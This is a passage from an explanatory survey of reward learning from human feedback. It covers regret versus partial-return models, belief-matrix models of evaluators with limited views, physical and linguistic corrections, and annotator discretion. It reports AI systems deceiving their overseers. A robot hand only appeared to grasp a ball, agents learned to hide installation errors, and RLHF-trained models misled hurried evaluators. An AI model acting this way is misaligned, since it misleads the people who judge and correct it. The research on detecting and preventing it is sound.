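To collect human preferences, Knox and colleagues used a simulated delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each move cost 1, or 2 on brick, and some squares held coins worth +1 or roadblocks worth −1. Participants learned these values as sums of money, drove the van and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The remaining 50 provided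 1,812 preferences.

Knox and colleagues then measured how well each model predicted these choices from the true reward function. They used average log loss, which is lower for better predictions.

| Feedback model | Log loss | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Weighted combination | 0.548 | 58% |

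Regret predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them very well. The last row shows a model that fits separate weights to partial return, the value of the state where the clip ends and the value of the state where it starts. When the weights are scaled so that partial return gets 1, the end state gets 0.94 and the start state gets −0.53. Pure regret would give 1 and −1, and pure partial return would give 0 and 0. On average, then, participants counted where the van ended up almost as much as pure regret would, but counted where it started only about half as much.

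The setting probably favoured regret. Participants had learned the exact rewards and practised the task, and the researchers kept only those who understood it. They also chose to include many pairs on which the two models disagreed. People supervising an expert system often cannot tell which action is best, and in that case they cannot judge regret accurately.

Knox and colleagues next tested whether a better model of the choices leads to better behaviour. They learned a reward function from the human preferences under each assumption and computed the best policy for it. Both assumptions always produced near-optimal policies with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret assumption did so more often with between 18 and 90.

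The gap was much larger when the researchers left out pairs in which a clip ended early. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 1, the regret assumption scored 0.999 and partial return scored −12.7. This is the second situation above, because without those pairs the comparisons contained no information about whether an extra move was good or bad. Including them, and fixing the reward after the end of a task at zero, largely solved the problem for partial return. However, fixing that reward at zero assumes that people saw no value in what follows the task, and someone may value the end of a task because it frees the van for another job.

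Partial return can be a safer assumption than regret. In simulations on 100 random grids, each model worked best on preferences it had generated. When each learner received preferences generated by the other model, the learner that assumed partial return did better than the one that assumed regret.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain why wrongly assuming that people judge partial return often does little harm. A learner that makes this assumption fits a score to each step so that the summed scores predict people's choices. If people are judging regret instead, the scores that fit are the *optimal advantages*, Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s). An action's optimal advantage is its regret with the sign reversed.

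In the example where every step has a true reward of −1, the optimal advantage is 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away. An agent that treats these advantages as rewards still heads for the goal, because doing so gives a total of 0, the highest possible. Knox and colleagues proved that whenever the best action in every state has an advantage of exactly 0, treating advantages as rewards gives the same optimal policies as the true reward. It can also make learning faster, because each step's advantage already shows whether the step was right.

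Scores fitted to real data are approximate and may all be too high or too low by the same constant. Suppose they are all 1.1 too high, so that a step towards the goal scores 1.1 and a step away scores −0.9. Each trip back and forth then scores 0.2. An agent that adds up its scores can get a higher total by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the scores are too low, an agent may end a task that it should continue.

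Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 simulated runs, comparing an agent that treated the scores as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 runs. The researchers correctly predicted which agent would do better in 73 of those, based on whether the total reward of the most rewarding loop was positive or negative.

Taking the highest-scoring action avoids the problem, because adding a constant to every score does not change which action scores highest. But this method is correct only if people judged regret. If they judged partial return, the scores are immediate rewards, and the agent ignores later rewards, as TAMER does with reward feedback. Advantages also depend on the surroundings in which people judged them. If a new wall blocks the usual route, a penalty of 1 per step still applies, but a score that favours turning left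 may no longer be correct.

### From single replies to multi-step agents

Partial return and regret predict the same choices when people compare two complete replies to the same prompt and nothing follows the reply. Both replies start from the same state, so V\* cancels, and the difference in regret is the difference between the two values of Q\*. Because nothing follows, each reply's Q\* is its reward, which is also its partial return.

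In a conversation with several turns, the learned score means different things depending on whether the person judged regret or immediate reward. A clarifying question may be worth little at the time but lead to a much better answer later, and only someone judging regret would count that later benefit. Knox and colleagues' 2023 paper discusses OpenAI's ChatGPT and DeepMind's Sparrow, whose developers trained them to give the highest-scoring reply to the current message without adding up scores over later turns. This is an unexplained decision to ignore the future if the scores are rewards, but it is correct if they are optimal advantages, which already include the future. Knox and colleagues point out that the code is the same in both cases.

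The interpretations require different training when an agent takes many steps and the designer adds up a score for each step. If the scores are advantages, errors in them can lead the agent to finish too early or continue unnecessarily. People may also compare partly finished attempts that have reached different points, in which case the values of the starting states no longer cancel.

Comparing complete attempts avoids part of this problem. In a task without randomness, partial return and regret give the same ranking of two attempts that start in the same state and run to the end. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) assume comparisons of complete attempts for a similar reason in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. The disadvantage is that each choice then covers many actions, which makes it harder to work out which of them mattered.

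Their experiments, like many in this field, used simulated preferences, which cannot show what people judge. For instance, *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) generated ratings from 1 to 10 by sorting clips by their discounted partial return, so a learner that assumes ratings reflect partial return is correct by construction.

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply regret to language models that reason in steps. They argue that people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue and what else the model could have done. Their method, RePO, defines the regret of a step as

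V\*(text so far) − Qμ(text so far, step)

where μ is the policy that actually wrote the solution. This differs from the regret in Knox and colleagues' work, which assumes the best possible continuation after each step. RePO builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It adds a term that measures how far the rest of the solution departs from what the best policy would write.

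RePO clearly outperformed DPO in most tests. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares replies, RePO raised the length-adjusted win rate from 24% to 37% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and from 33% to 55% for one with 4 billion. Results were mixed against KTO, a method based on a theory of how people respond to gains and losses. KTO did better with both models on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, and with the larger model on several mathematics tests.

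These results support RePO as a training method, but they are not evidence that people judge regret. The general preference data were synthetic, and the mathematics data ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones. A simpler version of RePO without the probabilities from μ performed almost as well overall, so modelling how the solutions were written may have contributed little to the gains.

Kim and colleagues also cut the endings off correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse. Adding these pairs to the training data helped DPO but hardly changed RePO, which they take as a sign that RePO already penalizes incomplete work, as people tend to. However, no person supplied those labels, and someone who expected a sound but unfinished solution to end correctly might rate it as highly as the full version. Kim and colleagues note that a preference between two unfinished attempts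 can reverse if the evaluator expects a bad continuation instead of a good one.

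## What the person believed had happened

In 2017 OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using feedback from people who watched video clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it. The people knew which clips they were judging and what they wanted to see, but they mistakenly believed the hand had grasped the ball, so their approval reinforced placing the hand in front of it.

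OpenAI fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge. This kind of fix works if someone notices the illusion and a better view is easy to provide. An AI agent that installs software or searches the web does much of its work out of the user's sight, and few people would read thousands of lines of logs to check it. Another option is to accept that people have a limited view and model what they conclude from it, which is the approach taken in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024).

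### A matrix of beliefs

Write s for a complete course of behaviour, G(s) for its return and o for what the person sees of it. B(s | o) is the probability that the person gives to s after seeing o. These probabilities form the *belief matrix* B, which has a row for each observation and a column for each course of behaviour. The person scores an observation by the return they expect, given their beliefs:

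(B·G)(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) · G(s)

When the person compares two observations, the Boltzmann rule applies to these scores instead of the true returns. In reward-rational choice, the person's beliefs are the grounding.

Standard training leaves out B and assumes the person saw everything. Lang and colleagues proved that if the same behaviour always produces the same observation, a learner trained this way on unlimited comparisons recovers B·G instead of G, up to a constant. The second stage of training therefore produces the policy whose behaviour looks best to the person.

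Suppose an agent may try to install some software, and the person sees only a log. A failed installation is worth −5, and an untouched system is worth 0. The agent can suppress error messages, so a blank log may mean that it tried nothing or that it hid a failure. A person who sees a blank log and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure scores it 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × (−5) = −1.

| What happened | Log | True return | Person's score |
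|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tried nothing | Blank | 0 | −1 |
| The installation failed and the agent hid it | Blank | −5 | −1 |
| The installation failed and the agent reported it | Error message | −5 | −5 |

By hiding the error, the agent gains 4 points, although the installation has failed just as badly.

The person's 20% estimate may have been accurate when they formed it. Lang and colleagues show that someone who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would be right on average, so the policy's apparent and true returns would be equal. But training changes the policy. Once the agent has learned to hide failures, far more than 20% of blank logs conceal one, and a person who still relies on the old estimate will rate blank logs too highly.

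### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of a course of behaviour is the amount by which the person's score exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the score falls below the true return, or zero if it doesn't. In the example, the hidden failure has an overestimation error of 4 and the untouched system has an underestimation error of 1.

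Lang and colleagues average these errors over everything a policy does, and compare the learned policy with one that is truly optimal. They define two faults:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the learned policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
- **Overjustification:** the learned policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true return. The agent corrects the person's doubts at a cost that isn't worth paying.

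Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

Their main theorem covers cases in which the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best. If observations are deterministic, the learned policy must then show at least one of the two faults. The reason is a short piece of accounting. For any policy,

apparent return − true return = average overestimation − average underestimation

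Switching from the truly optimal policy to the learned one raises the apparent return and lowers the true return, so the left side goes up. The right side must go up by the same amount, which means overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. The theorem also applies to policies trained with DPO. It shows what a suboptimal policy that results from a limited view must look like, but not how often a limited view leads to one.

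A fuller version of the installation example shows both faults. The agent installs a first package, worth 1, and may then try a second. Success adds 10 and a reported failure subtracts 5. A hidden failure subtracts 6, because the person also dislikes the concealment. In the first case below, the second installation succeeds half the time, and a person who sees no message thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. In the second case, it succeeds 10% of the time, and a person who sees no message thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely.

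| After the first package, the agent | True return, case 1 | Apparent return, case 1 | True return, case 2 | Apparent return, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| tries the second and reports errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| tries the second and hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

The highest figure in each column is in bold. In the first case, standard training favours hiding errors, which looks better than honest reporting but is worse. This problem is called deceptive inflation. In the second case, the agent should stop, but the suspicious person would take a blank log for a cover-up. The agent therefore attempts an installation that fails nine times in ten, because a visible failure looks better, a problem called overjustification. Lang and colleagues trained agents on a simulated person's choices in both cases, and the agents behaved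 as predicted in the table.

Making evaluators more suspicious therefore doesn't always help, because it discourages agents from hiding failures but also penalises an agent that rightly did nothing. In another of their examples, the agent fills the log with details that the person would rather not read, because a success that leaves little in the log looks too much like no attempt.

### When knowing the beliefs is enough

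Suppose the learner knows B exactly. In the first example it knows that a blank log means "nothing tried" with probability 0.8 and "hidden failure" with probability 0.2. If u is the value of an untouched system and h the value of a hidden failure, the person's score gives

0.8u + 0.2h = −1

This is one equation with two unknowns. The true values, u = 0 and h = −5, satisfy it, but so do u = −5 and h = 15. More scores for blank logs would only give the same equation again. A learner that settled on the second solution would train the agent to fail and hide the failure, even though its model of the person's beliefs was perfect.

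The learner can work out h and u by using one feature for both reported and hidden failures. It knows from logs with error messages that a reported failure is worth −5. If a failure is equally bad whether or not the agent reports it, then h, the value of a hidden failure, is also −5, and the equation gives u = 0 for an untouched system. But if the person also dislikes concealment, so that h is really −6, they will score a blank log at −1.2. The learner, still assuming that h is −5, will then wrongly conclude that an untouched system is worth −0.25.

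Lang and colleagues' general rule is that two return functions produce the same choices whenever they differ by a constant plus some function G′ for which B·G′ = 0, meaning that G′ averages to zero under every belief the person forms. G′ must also be a sum of rewards for individual states, because returns are such sums. The paper calls the set of such functions the *ambiguity*. The return is identifiable exactly when this set contains only the zero function.

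If the person sees everything, there is no ambiguity. If different behaviours always produce the same observation, B alone loses information, and only the restriction to sums of rewards can make up for it. The restriction does so in one of their examples, where an agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a package for numerical work. A log that mentions only Python could mean that the agent stopped there or that it installed NumPy quietly. But the person can recognise three other outcomes for certain: doing nothing, failing at once, and installing Python before failing on NumPy. Comparing the scores for the first two shows how much a failure lowers the score. Adding that amount back to the third score gives the value of stopping after Python, and the score for the unclear log then gives the value of the quiet installation.

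Random noise can do less damage than a systematic blind spot. Lang and colleagues proved that the return is identifiable if the person sees a noisy version of the behaviour, the noise process is mathematically reversible, and the person updates their beliefs correctly from a prior that rules nothing out. The learner doesn't need a record of what the person saw each time, but it does need correct models of the noise and of how the person interprets what they see.

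They also tested a learner that took the simulated person's beliefs into account. Standard training found the optimal policy in none of the four settings, while the belief-aware learner found it in three. In the fourth, ambiguity remained and the agent still hid its errors. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck. In another example, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the person's limited view.

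No designer will know B exactly, so it matters how errors in B affect the result. If there is no ambiguity and the error in B is at most ρ, for a small enough ρ, Lang and colleagues proved that

error in the learned return ≤ ρ · (size of G) · K

where K is a number that depends on B. The error in the return therefore shrinks in proportion to the error in B, but K can be large. Suppose again that every failure is worth −5 and that the learner underestimates the person's suspicion of blank logs by five percentage points. If the true figure is 20% and the learner assumes 15%, it values an untouched system at −0.29 instead of 0. If the true figure is 95% and it assumes 90%, it arrives at −2.5. In the second case the person's score depends so little on the untouched system that a small mistake about their beliefs swamps it. The theorem offers no protection when ambiguity remains, and bounds for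 other errors in the feedback model need separate arguments.

### Beliefs about features

People do not assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events inside a computer, and nobody could write such a matrix down. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace it with beliefs about features. They assume that the return depends on how strongly each feature is present:

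true return = Σ (actual strength of feature) · (value of feature)

person's score = Σ (believed strength of feature) · (value of feature)

The feature values are the same in both lines. If the learner knows the believed strengths, it can work out the values from the scores and then apply them to the actual strengths. This also covers people who see everything but cannot understand it, such as someone who reads a whole mathematical proof but cannot tell whether it is correct.

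In one of Lang and Forré's examples, people evaluate computer code. Suppose, with invented scores, that two identical programs contain a security flaw. The evaluator misses the flaw in the first program and gives it a 3, but notices the flaw in the second and gives it a −2. The difference implies that the flaw is worth −5. A learner that knows the evaluator missed the first flaw can correct that program's score to −2. But if the evaluator never notices a flaw in any program, their scores contain no information about how bad flaws are, and a reward function that favours flaws fits the data as well as one that penalises them.

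Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if the scores determine the return of every possible behaviour. This is true whenever the actual features of any behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that people believed they saw in various observations. People can make many mistakes and still meet this condition, but they must sometimes notice each harmful feature that can occur, and not always together with the same other features.

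Prior knowledge about people's values can also make a model complete. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a small version of the robot-hand problem, in which a hand on a two-by-two grid should press a button. The evaluator looks from below and cannot tell how far up the hand or the button is. If the learner allows any reward for pressing, it can add a bonus in one arrangement and an equal penalty in its mirror image. The two arrangements look the same from below, so the bonus and penalty cancel in the person's scores. If the learner assumes that people don't care whether the scene is mirrored, the scores determine the return.

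The learner in this example doesn't need the person's list of features. The person may think only "the hand is next to the button", while the learner records exact positions. Lang and Forré say that one belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and scores that the other allows. They proved that if a complete model covers the person's true model, it leads to the correct return, even if the two models use different features. The learner's model covers the person's whenever a linear formula converts the learner's features into the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believed.

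This means the model need not be exact, but a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, and usually more if it makes distinctions that the person does not. A designer who adds features to be safe may therefore need more varied observations, or stronger assumptions about people's values, to make the model complete.

### Building a belief model from an AI system

Lang and Forré suggest using foundation models, large AI models trained on broad data, to supply the features. One model receives the full behaviour, and its internal activations are the actual features. A second model receives only what the person saw, and its activations represent the person's beliefs. The designer fits a linear reward to the second model's activations to predict the person's feedback, then applies it to the first model's activations. They hope that human concepts correspond to linear combinations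 of these activations, as research on the internals of language models suggests.

The difficult part is making the second model misunderstand things in the same way as the person. Lang and Forré offer three ideas:

- If the person's only handicap is missing information, use the same model for both roles but show it only what the person saw.
- Instruct the model to think like a typical human evaluator.
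- Use an earlier, less capable version of the model from partway through its training.

The first idea is the most convincing, because a capable model cannot get any more information from a blank log than a person can. It is also close to ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is fitted without the information that was hidden from the person. The second is weaker, because a model told to answer like a person may change what it writes while its activations still represent the flaw that the person would miss. The third assumes that a half-trained model misses the same things as a human evaluator, and there is little reason to expect that.

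Lang and Forré describe the proposal as preliminary, and it appears to remain untested. They recommend starting with simulated people whose beliefs are known, and separately checking whether a model can reproduce human beliefs in its activations. Neither Lang paper estimates a belief matrix from real people.

Experiments have given more support to the warning than to the remedy. Lang and Forré cite 2024 work by Wen and colleagues, who found that RLHF taught language models to mislead people with little time or expertise, so that the models' answers and programs seemed better than they were. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a model from the Llama 3 family. RLHF raised the share of cases in which the model made an explicitly positive claim from 20.9% to 84.5% when the truth was unknown, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the truth was negative. This is what deceptive inflation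 would look like, but the figures measure the model's claims, not what evaluators believed, so they do not test the belief model directly.

Evaluators can also be wrong about the future. Someone may see all of an assistant's advice, rate it highly, and then regret a month later that they followed it. *RLHS* (2025) separates this *misprediction* from the problem Lang and colleagues studied, in which the person's benefit is settled by the end of the interaction. A belief matrix over past behaviour would not capture the mistake, because the person is right about what has happened so far.

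*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) further trains language models on whole conversations to make them less deceptive. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, group this method with Lang and colleagues' model because both specify the evaluator's possible beliefs in advance. They argue that beliefs specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended agent tasks, and instead train a monitor that reads the full record of what the agent did.

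## Which criterion the person had in mind

A person may judge the right action, see exactly what happened and still care about only part of it. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup too high above a table, and someone pushes the arm down. The push also tilts the cup, because an arm with seven joints is hard to move in just one way. The robot can measure both changes but can't tell from its sensors which one the person wanted.

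### One push, several features

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied robots that learn from such pushes in the middle of a task. The reward in their work is a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to the table, and the robot has to learn the weights. It first bends its planned path smoothly around the point of the push and treats the new path as the one the person wanted. If Φ stands for the total of each feature along a path, the ordinary update is

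new weights = old weights + α · (Φ(wanted path) − Φ(planned path))

where α sets the size of the change. Every feature that the push increased gains weight, and every feature that it decreased loses weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the push raises closeness to the table by 0.4 and lowers the cup's uprightness by 0.3. If α is 1, the robot raises the weight on closeness by 0.4, as the person wanted, but it also lowers the weight on uprightness by 0.3. The person must then push again to stop it spilling the coffee.

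Losey and colleagues' alternative, *one-at-a-time* learning, assumes that the person meant to change only one feature at any moment. The robot guesses which one and leaves the other weights alone. To make the guess, it considers what an ideal correction of each feature would look like. Let J_i be the direction in which the features of the robot's best path would move if the weight on feature i changed, and let ΔΦ be the change that the push actually caused. Then

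P(ΔΦ, if the person meant feature i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|)

The robot can't compute J_i fast enough during a push, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. With all features scaled to the same sensitivity, the most likely target is the feature that changed most. In the example, that feature is closeness to the table, so its weight rises by 0.4 and the weight on uprightness stays the same.

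This amounts to giving every feature the same prior probability of being the one the person meant, then keeping only the one that the evidence makes most probable. The robot can then update with much more confidence than the evidence supports. With only these two features, the simplified formula gives closeness a probability of 52% and uprightness 48%, but the robot updates its weights as if the person certainly meant closeness.

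In simulations with perfect corrections, the two updates worked equally well. Losey and colleagues then simulated a person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body by accident. This person had to correct the ordinary learner at an average of 5.24 time steps, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time learner. The accidental pulls were mostly in one direction, so the ordinary learner inferred that the person wanted the cup close by, which the person then had to correct.

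Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a cup across a table. They saw the robot's initial path and the path they should teach it. In one task only the cup's height was wrong, and in the other both its height and its angle were wrong. The table below compares one-at-a-time learning with the ordinary update.

| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
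| Match between learned and correct weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Height of the cup on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Angle of the cup on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Time and force the person needed | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Participants also felt they had to undo fewer mistaken lessons with the one-at-a-time robot, though they did not feel more successful at teaching it.

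Surprisingly, the one-at-a-time robot learned the cup's height less well than the ordinary learner in the first task, even though only height needed correcting and the one-feature assumption should have been right. Losey and colleagues suggest that the method is more useful when the teaching task is complex. Another possible reason is that some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it. The one-at-a-time robot would then have updated the angle and ignored the change in height, while the ordinary learner would have used both.

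The assumption can fail in other ways. Someone may lower the cup and straighten it in a single movement, and the robot will learn only from the larger change. The shortcut for J_i also ignores links between features, such as when carrying the cup lower means taking a longer path. The most serious failure occurs when the person has in mind a criterion that the robot doesn't represent. If someone pushes the arm away from a laptop and the robot represents only height and angle, it will still choose one of those. The participants in the study knew in advance which features the robot could learn, and Losey and colleagues point out that real tasks involve more features, some less intuitive.

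### Words that name their target

People can reduce this guessing by saying what they mean. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) built learners that handled three kinds of message. The learners split each message into its sentiment, a number for how positive it is, and the features it refers to.

| Kind of message | Example | Features it refers to |
|---|---|---|
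| Evaluation | "Good job" | Those of the learner's latest behaviour |
| Instruction | "You should have gone to the living room" | Those of the action the speaker names |
| Description | "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" | The ones the speaker names |

The learner then looks for feature values that explain the sentiments:

sentiment = Σ (share of the message about the feature) · (value of the feature) + noise

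They tested this in a game where a learner steers a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes. Only the teacher can see what each shape is worth, and after each round the teacher can type any message to the learner.

A message that names a feature is much more informative than general praise. The learner starts with an estimate of 0 for each kind of shape and a standard deviation of 5. If the teacher types "Blue squares are good" with a sentiment of 10, then under Sumers and colleagues' settings the estimate for blue squares rises to 9.8 and its standard deviation falls to 0.7. If the teacher instead types "Good job", with the same sentiment, after the learner collects one blue square and one pink circle, the estimates for both rise to 9.6, but their standard deviations fall only to 3.6. More praise for the same pair would never show which of the two the teacher liked.

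When 104 pairs of people played the game, however, teachers often did not name their target, although they could say exactly what they meant. Evaluations appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34% and instructions in 6%. Teachers typically began by describing the good shapes, then switched to praise as the learner improved and there was less reason to be explicit.

Sumers and colleagues then paired each of 148 new teachers with an artificial learner. The scores below are percentages of the highest possible score, averaged over ten rounds.

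| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Literal: uses only the stated sentiment and features | 34.7 |
| Neural network trained on the earlier games | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic: also makes assumptions about what speakers leave out | 42.8 |
| Human, who could also see the score | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner makes two extra assumptions. If a teacher mentions something without any sentiment, as in "pink circles", it treats the message as positive. It also lowers its estimates for features the teacher doesn't mention, assuming that people mention what matters. Both are guesses about intent, and they clearly helped in this game. The second would be risky for a household robot, because an owner who complains about the kitchen today may still care about the living room.

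The literal and pragmatic learners relied on word lists for a handful of colours and shapes. Developers can now use a language model to interpret comments without such lists, but much of the data used to train chatbots contains no comments.

### What a preference label leaves out

An annotator who compares two chatbot replies may weigh accuracy, tone, safety and length, but the dataset records only the choice. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, tried to recover some of the missing information by giving reward models four extra measurements: a reply's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it matched the prompt. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ten models that used only the text scored below 0.74 on a measure of how well they separated preferred from rejected replies, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The extra measurements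 raised the best score to 0.84. They help predict choices, but a correlation between length and choice does not show that annotators were judging length.

Developers often give annotators principles, such as "be helpful" or "avoid harm", but the principles can conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, use the term *alignment discretion* for the freedom that annotators have to decide which reply is better in light of the principles. They measured it with 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked the public how chatbots should behave. For each pair of replies, the language model GPT-4o decided which one followed each principle better, or that neither did. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

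- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours a reply, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one reply and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either reply.

In one conflict between principles, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some for a résumé. "Be helpful" favoured a reply that offered to help fix the résumé, while "prioritize common good" favoured one that questioned the false claims. The annotator preferred the second reply. Buyl and colleagues examined two datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset from Peking University. Conflicts made up 15–20% of the pairs in them.

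*Arbitrariness* here is the share of consensus pairs in which the annotator chose the reply that the principles opposed. It was 28.9% in Anthropic's data. In the Peking University data it was 14.4% when annotators judged which reply was better overall, 20.0% when they judged helpfulness and 14.0% when they judged safety.

"Arbitrary" is too strong for these choices. Each principle was irrelevant to more than half of the pairs, so a consensus could rest on a single principle. An annotator who went against it might have made a mistake, applied a criterion that was not on the list, or interpreted a principle differently from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o acted as the annotator, it opposed the consensus in less than 1% of cases, which mostly shows that it agreed with itself. The figures do show that a learner can't safely assume that annotators were applying a particular list of principles.

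When principles conflict, annotators' choices show which ones they put first. Buyl and colleagues fitted the Bradley–Terry model to these conflicts, with principles in place of replies, so that a principle with a higher weight is more likely to win. In Anthropic's harmlessness data, annotators gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, and no principle won every conflict.

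The Peking University annotators seem to have had different priorities. Their overall choices ranked 25.6% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from their choices about helpfulness, and 32.1% in the opposite order from their choices about safety. Buyl and colleagues infer that helpfulness counted for more than safety in the overall choices, but this is only suggestive because the gap is small compared with its margin of error. Both groups were labelling data meant for safety training, but a developer who pools the two datasets would combine annotators who ranked helpfulness low with others who may have ranked it high.

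Reward models learn these priorities from the labels. The ones that Buyl and colleagues trained ordered only 14–21% of pairs of principles differently from the human annotators. Language models trained with those reward models disagreed with the annotators on 44–71% of pairs, and were no closer to them than before the training. But Buyl and colleagues measured a language model's priorities by asking it to choose between two existing replies, whereas RLHF trains a model to write its own. Razeghi (2026) points out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that such a test can't show how often a model would refuse, ask a question or favour one principle over another when it answers freely.

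A longer or more precise list of principles would not remove the problem. Buyl and colleagues expect that adding principles would settle some cases of indifference but create more conflicts. Razeghi argues more generally that a principle can't determine how people should apply it to a particular case, so someone always has to make a further judgement. That judgement may come from the annotator, the instructions or a rule for breaking ties, and its source can't be identified from the final label.

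### Feedback in conversation

Chatbot users often give reasons. They write "that's wrong", ask for more detail or rephrase a request that the chatbot misunderstood. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two large collections of conversations: WildChat, which records everyday use of OpenAI's models, and LMSYS, which comes from a website where people compare chatbots. In the roughly 110 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback on an earlier reply, and most of that feedback was negative.

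Praise was rarer and harder to interpret. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for not refusing an improper request. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to talk the model out of its safety rules, and their praise encouraged it to continue. A learner that treats such praise as a sign of quality will learn to comply with harmful requests. The users may have been steering the model rather than evaluating it, just as people used rewards to steer the simulated robot Sophie towards its next action.

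These comparisons relied on a language model to find the feedback. In the hand-labelled conversations, the model found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

Liu and colleagues next tested whether the content of a complaint helps with training. They collected replies that users had complained about and asked a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, to write better ones. They gave it either the original request alone or the request along with the first reply and the complaint. They trained two small models from 2023 on the new replies and used GPT-4 to score them on MT-Bench (a set of short questions) and WildBench (a set of longer, more detailed requests from real users).

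| Source of complaints | Model trained | MT-Bench, without → with the complaint | WildBench, without → with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of the four tests on short questions and made no difference in the other. It hurt in all four tests on detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training taught models to guess what users want but haven't said, which is unhelpful when users have already said exactly what they want.

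The training examples make this plausible. Each one pairs the original request with a reply that satisfies the user's later complaint, but omits the complaint itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* describes a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A model trained to answer the first request with a vegan recipe would learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. An AI evaluator judged that only 47.9% of the complaints in the study should apply to every user who makes the same request, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its verdicts. The other complaints may clearly show what one user wanted but are a poor guide to what others want.

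The same study, from September 2026, argues that complaints are nevertheless more useful than Liu and colleagues' results suggest, and that using AI judges to compare replies hides this. The researchers kept only complaints that should apply to everyone and had two models improve the replies with and without seeing them. In real conversations, the larger model fixed 89% of the problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, while the smaller model fixed 53% and 26%. When only the reply written with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge preferred that reply in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. The judge tended to reward improvements in style and miss corrections of substance.

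This is a serious objection to Liu and colleagues' evaluation, which also relied on AI judges, but it does not overturn their training results. The 2026 study trained no models. It also counted a problem as fixed if an AI evaluator judged that the new reply addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has been shown the complaint. Human checks agreed well with this evaluator on errors the researchers had planted, but only weakly on real conversations (0.81 and 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If the judges' bias fully explained the training results, it would also have to explain why the same training led to good scores on MT-Bench.

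It can also be unclear which reply a complaint refers to. Liu and colleagues assumed it was always the latest one, but they acknowledge that users sometimes want to revise an earlier answer.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

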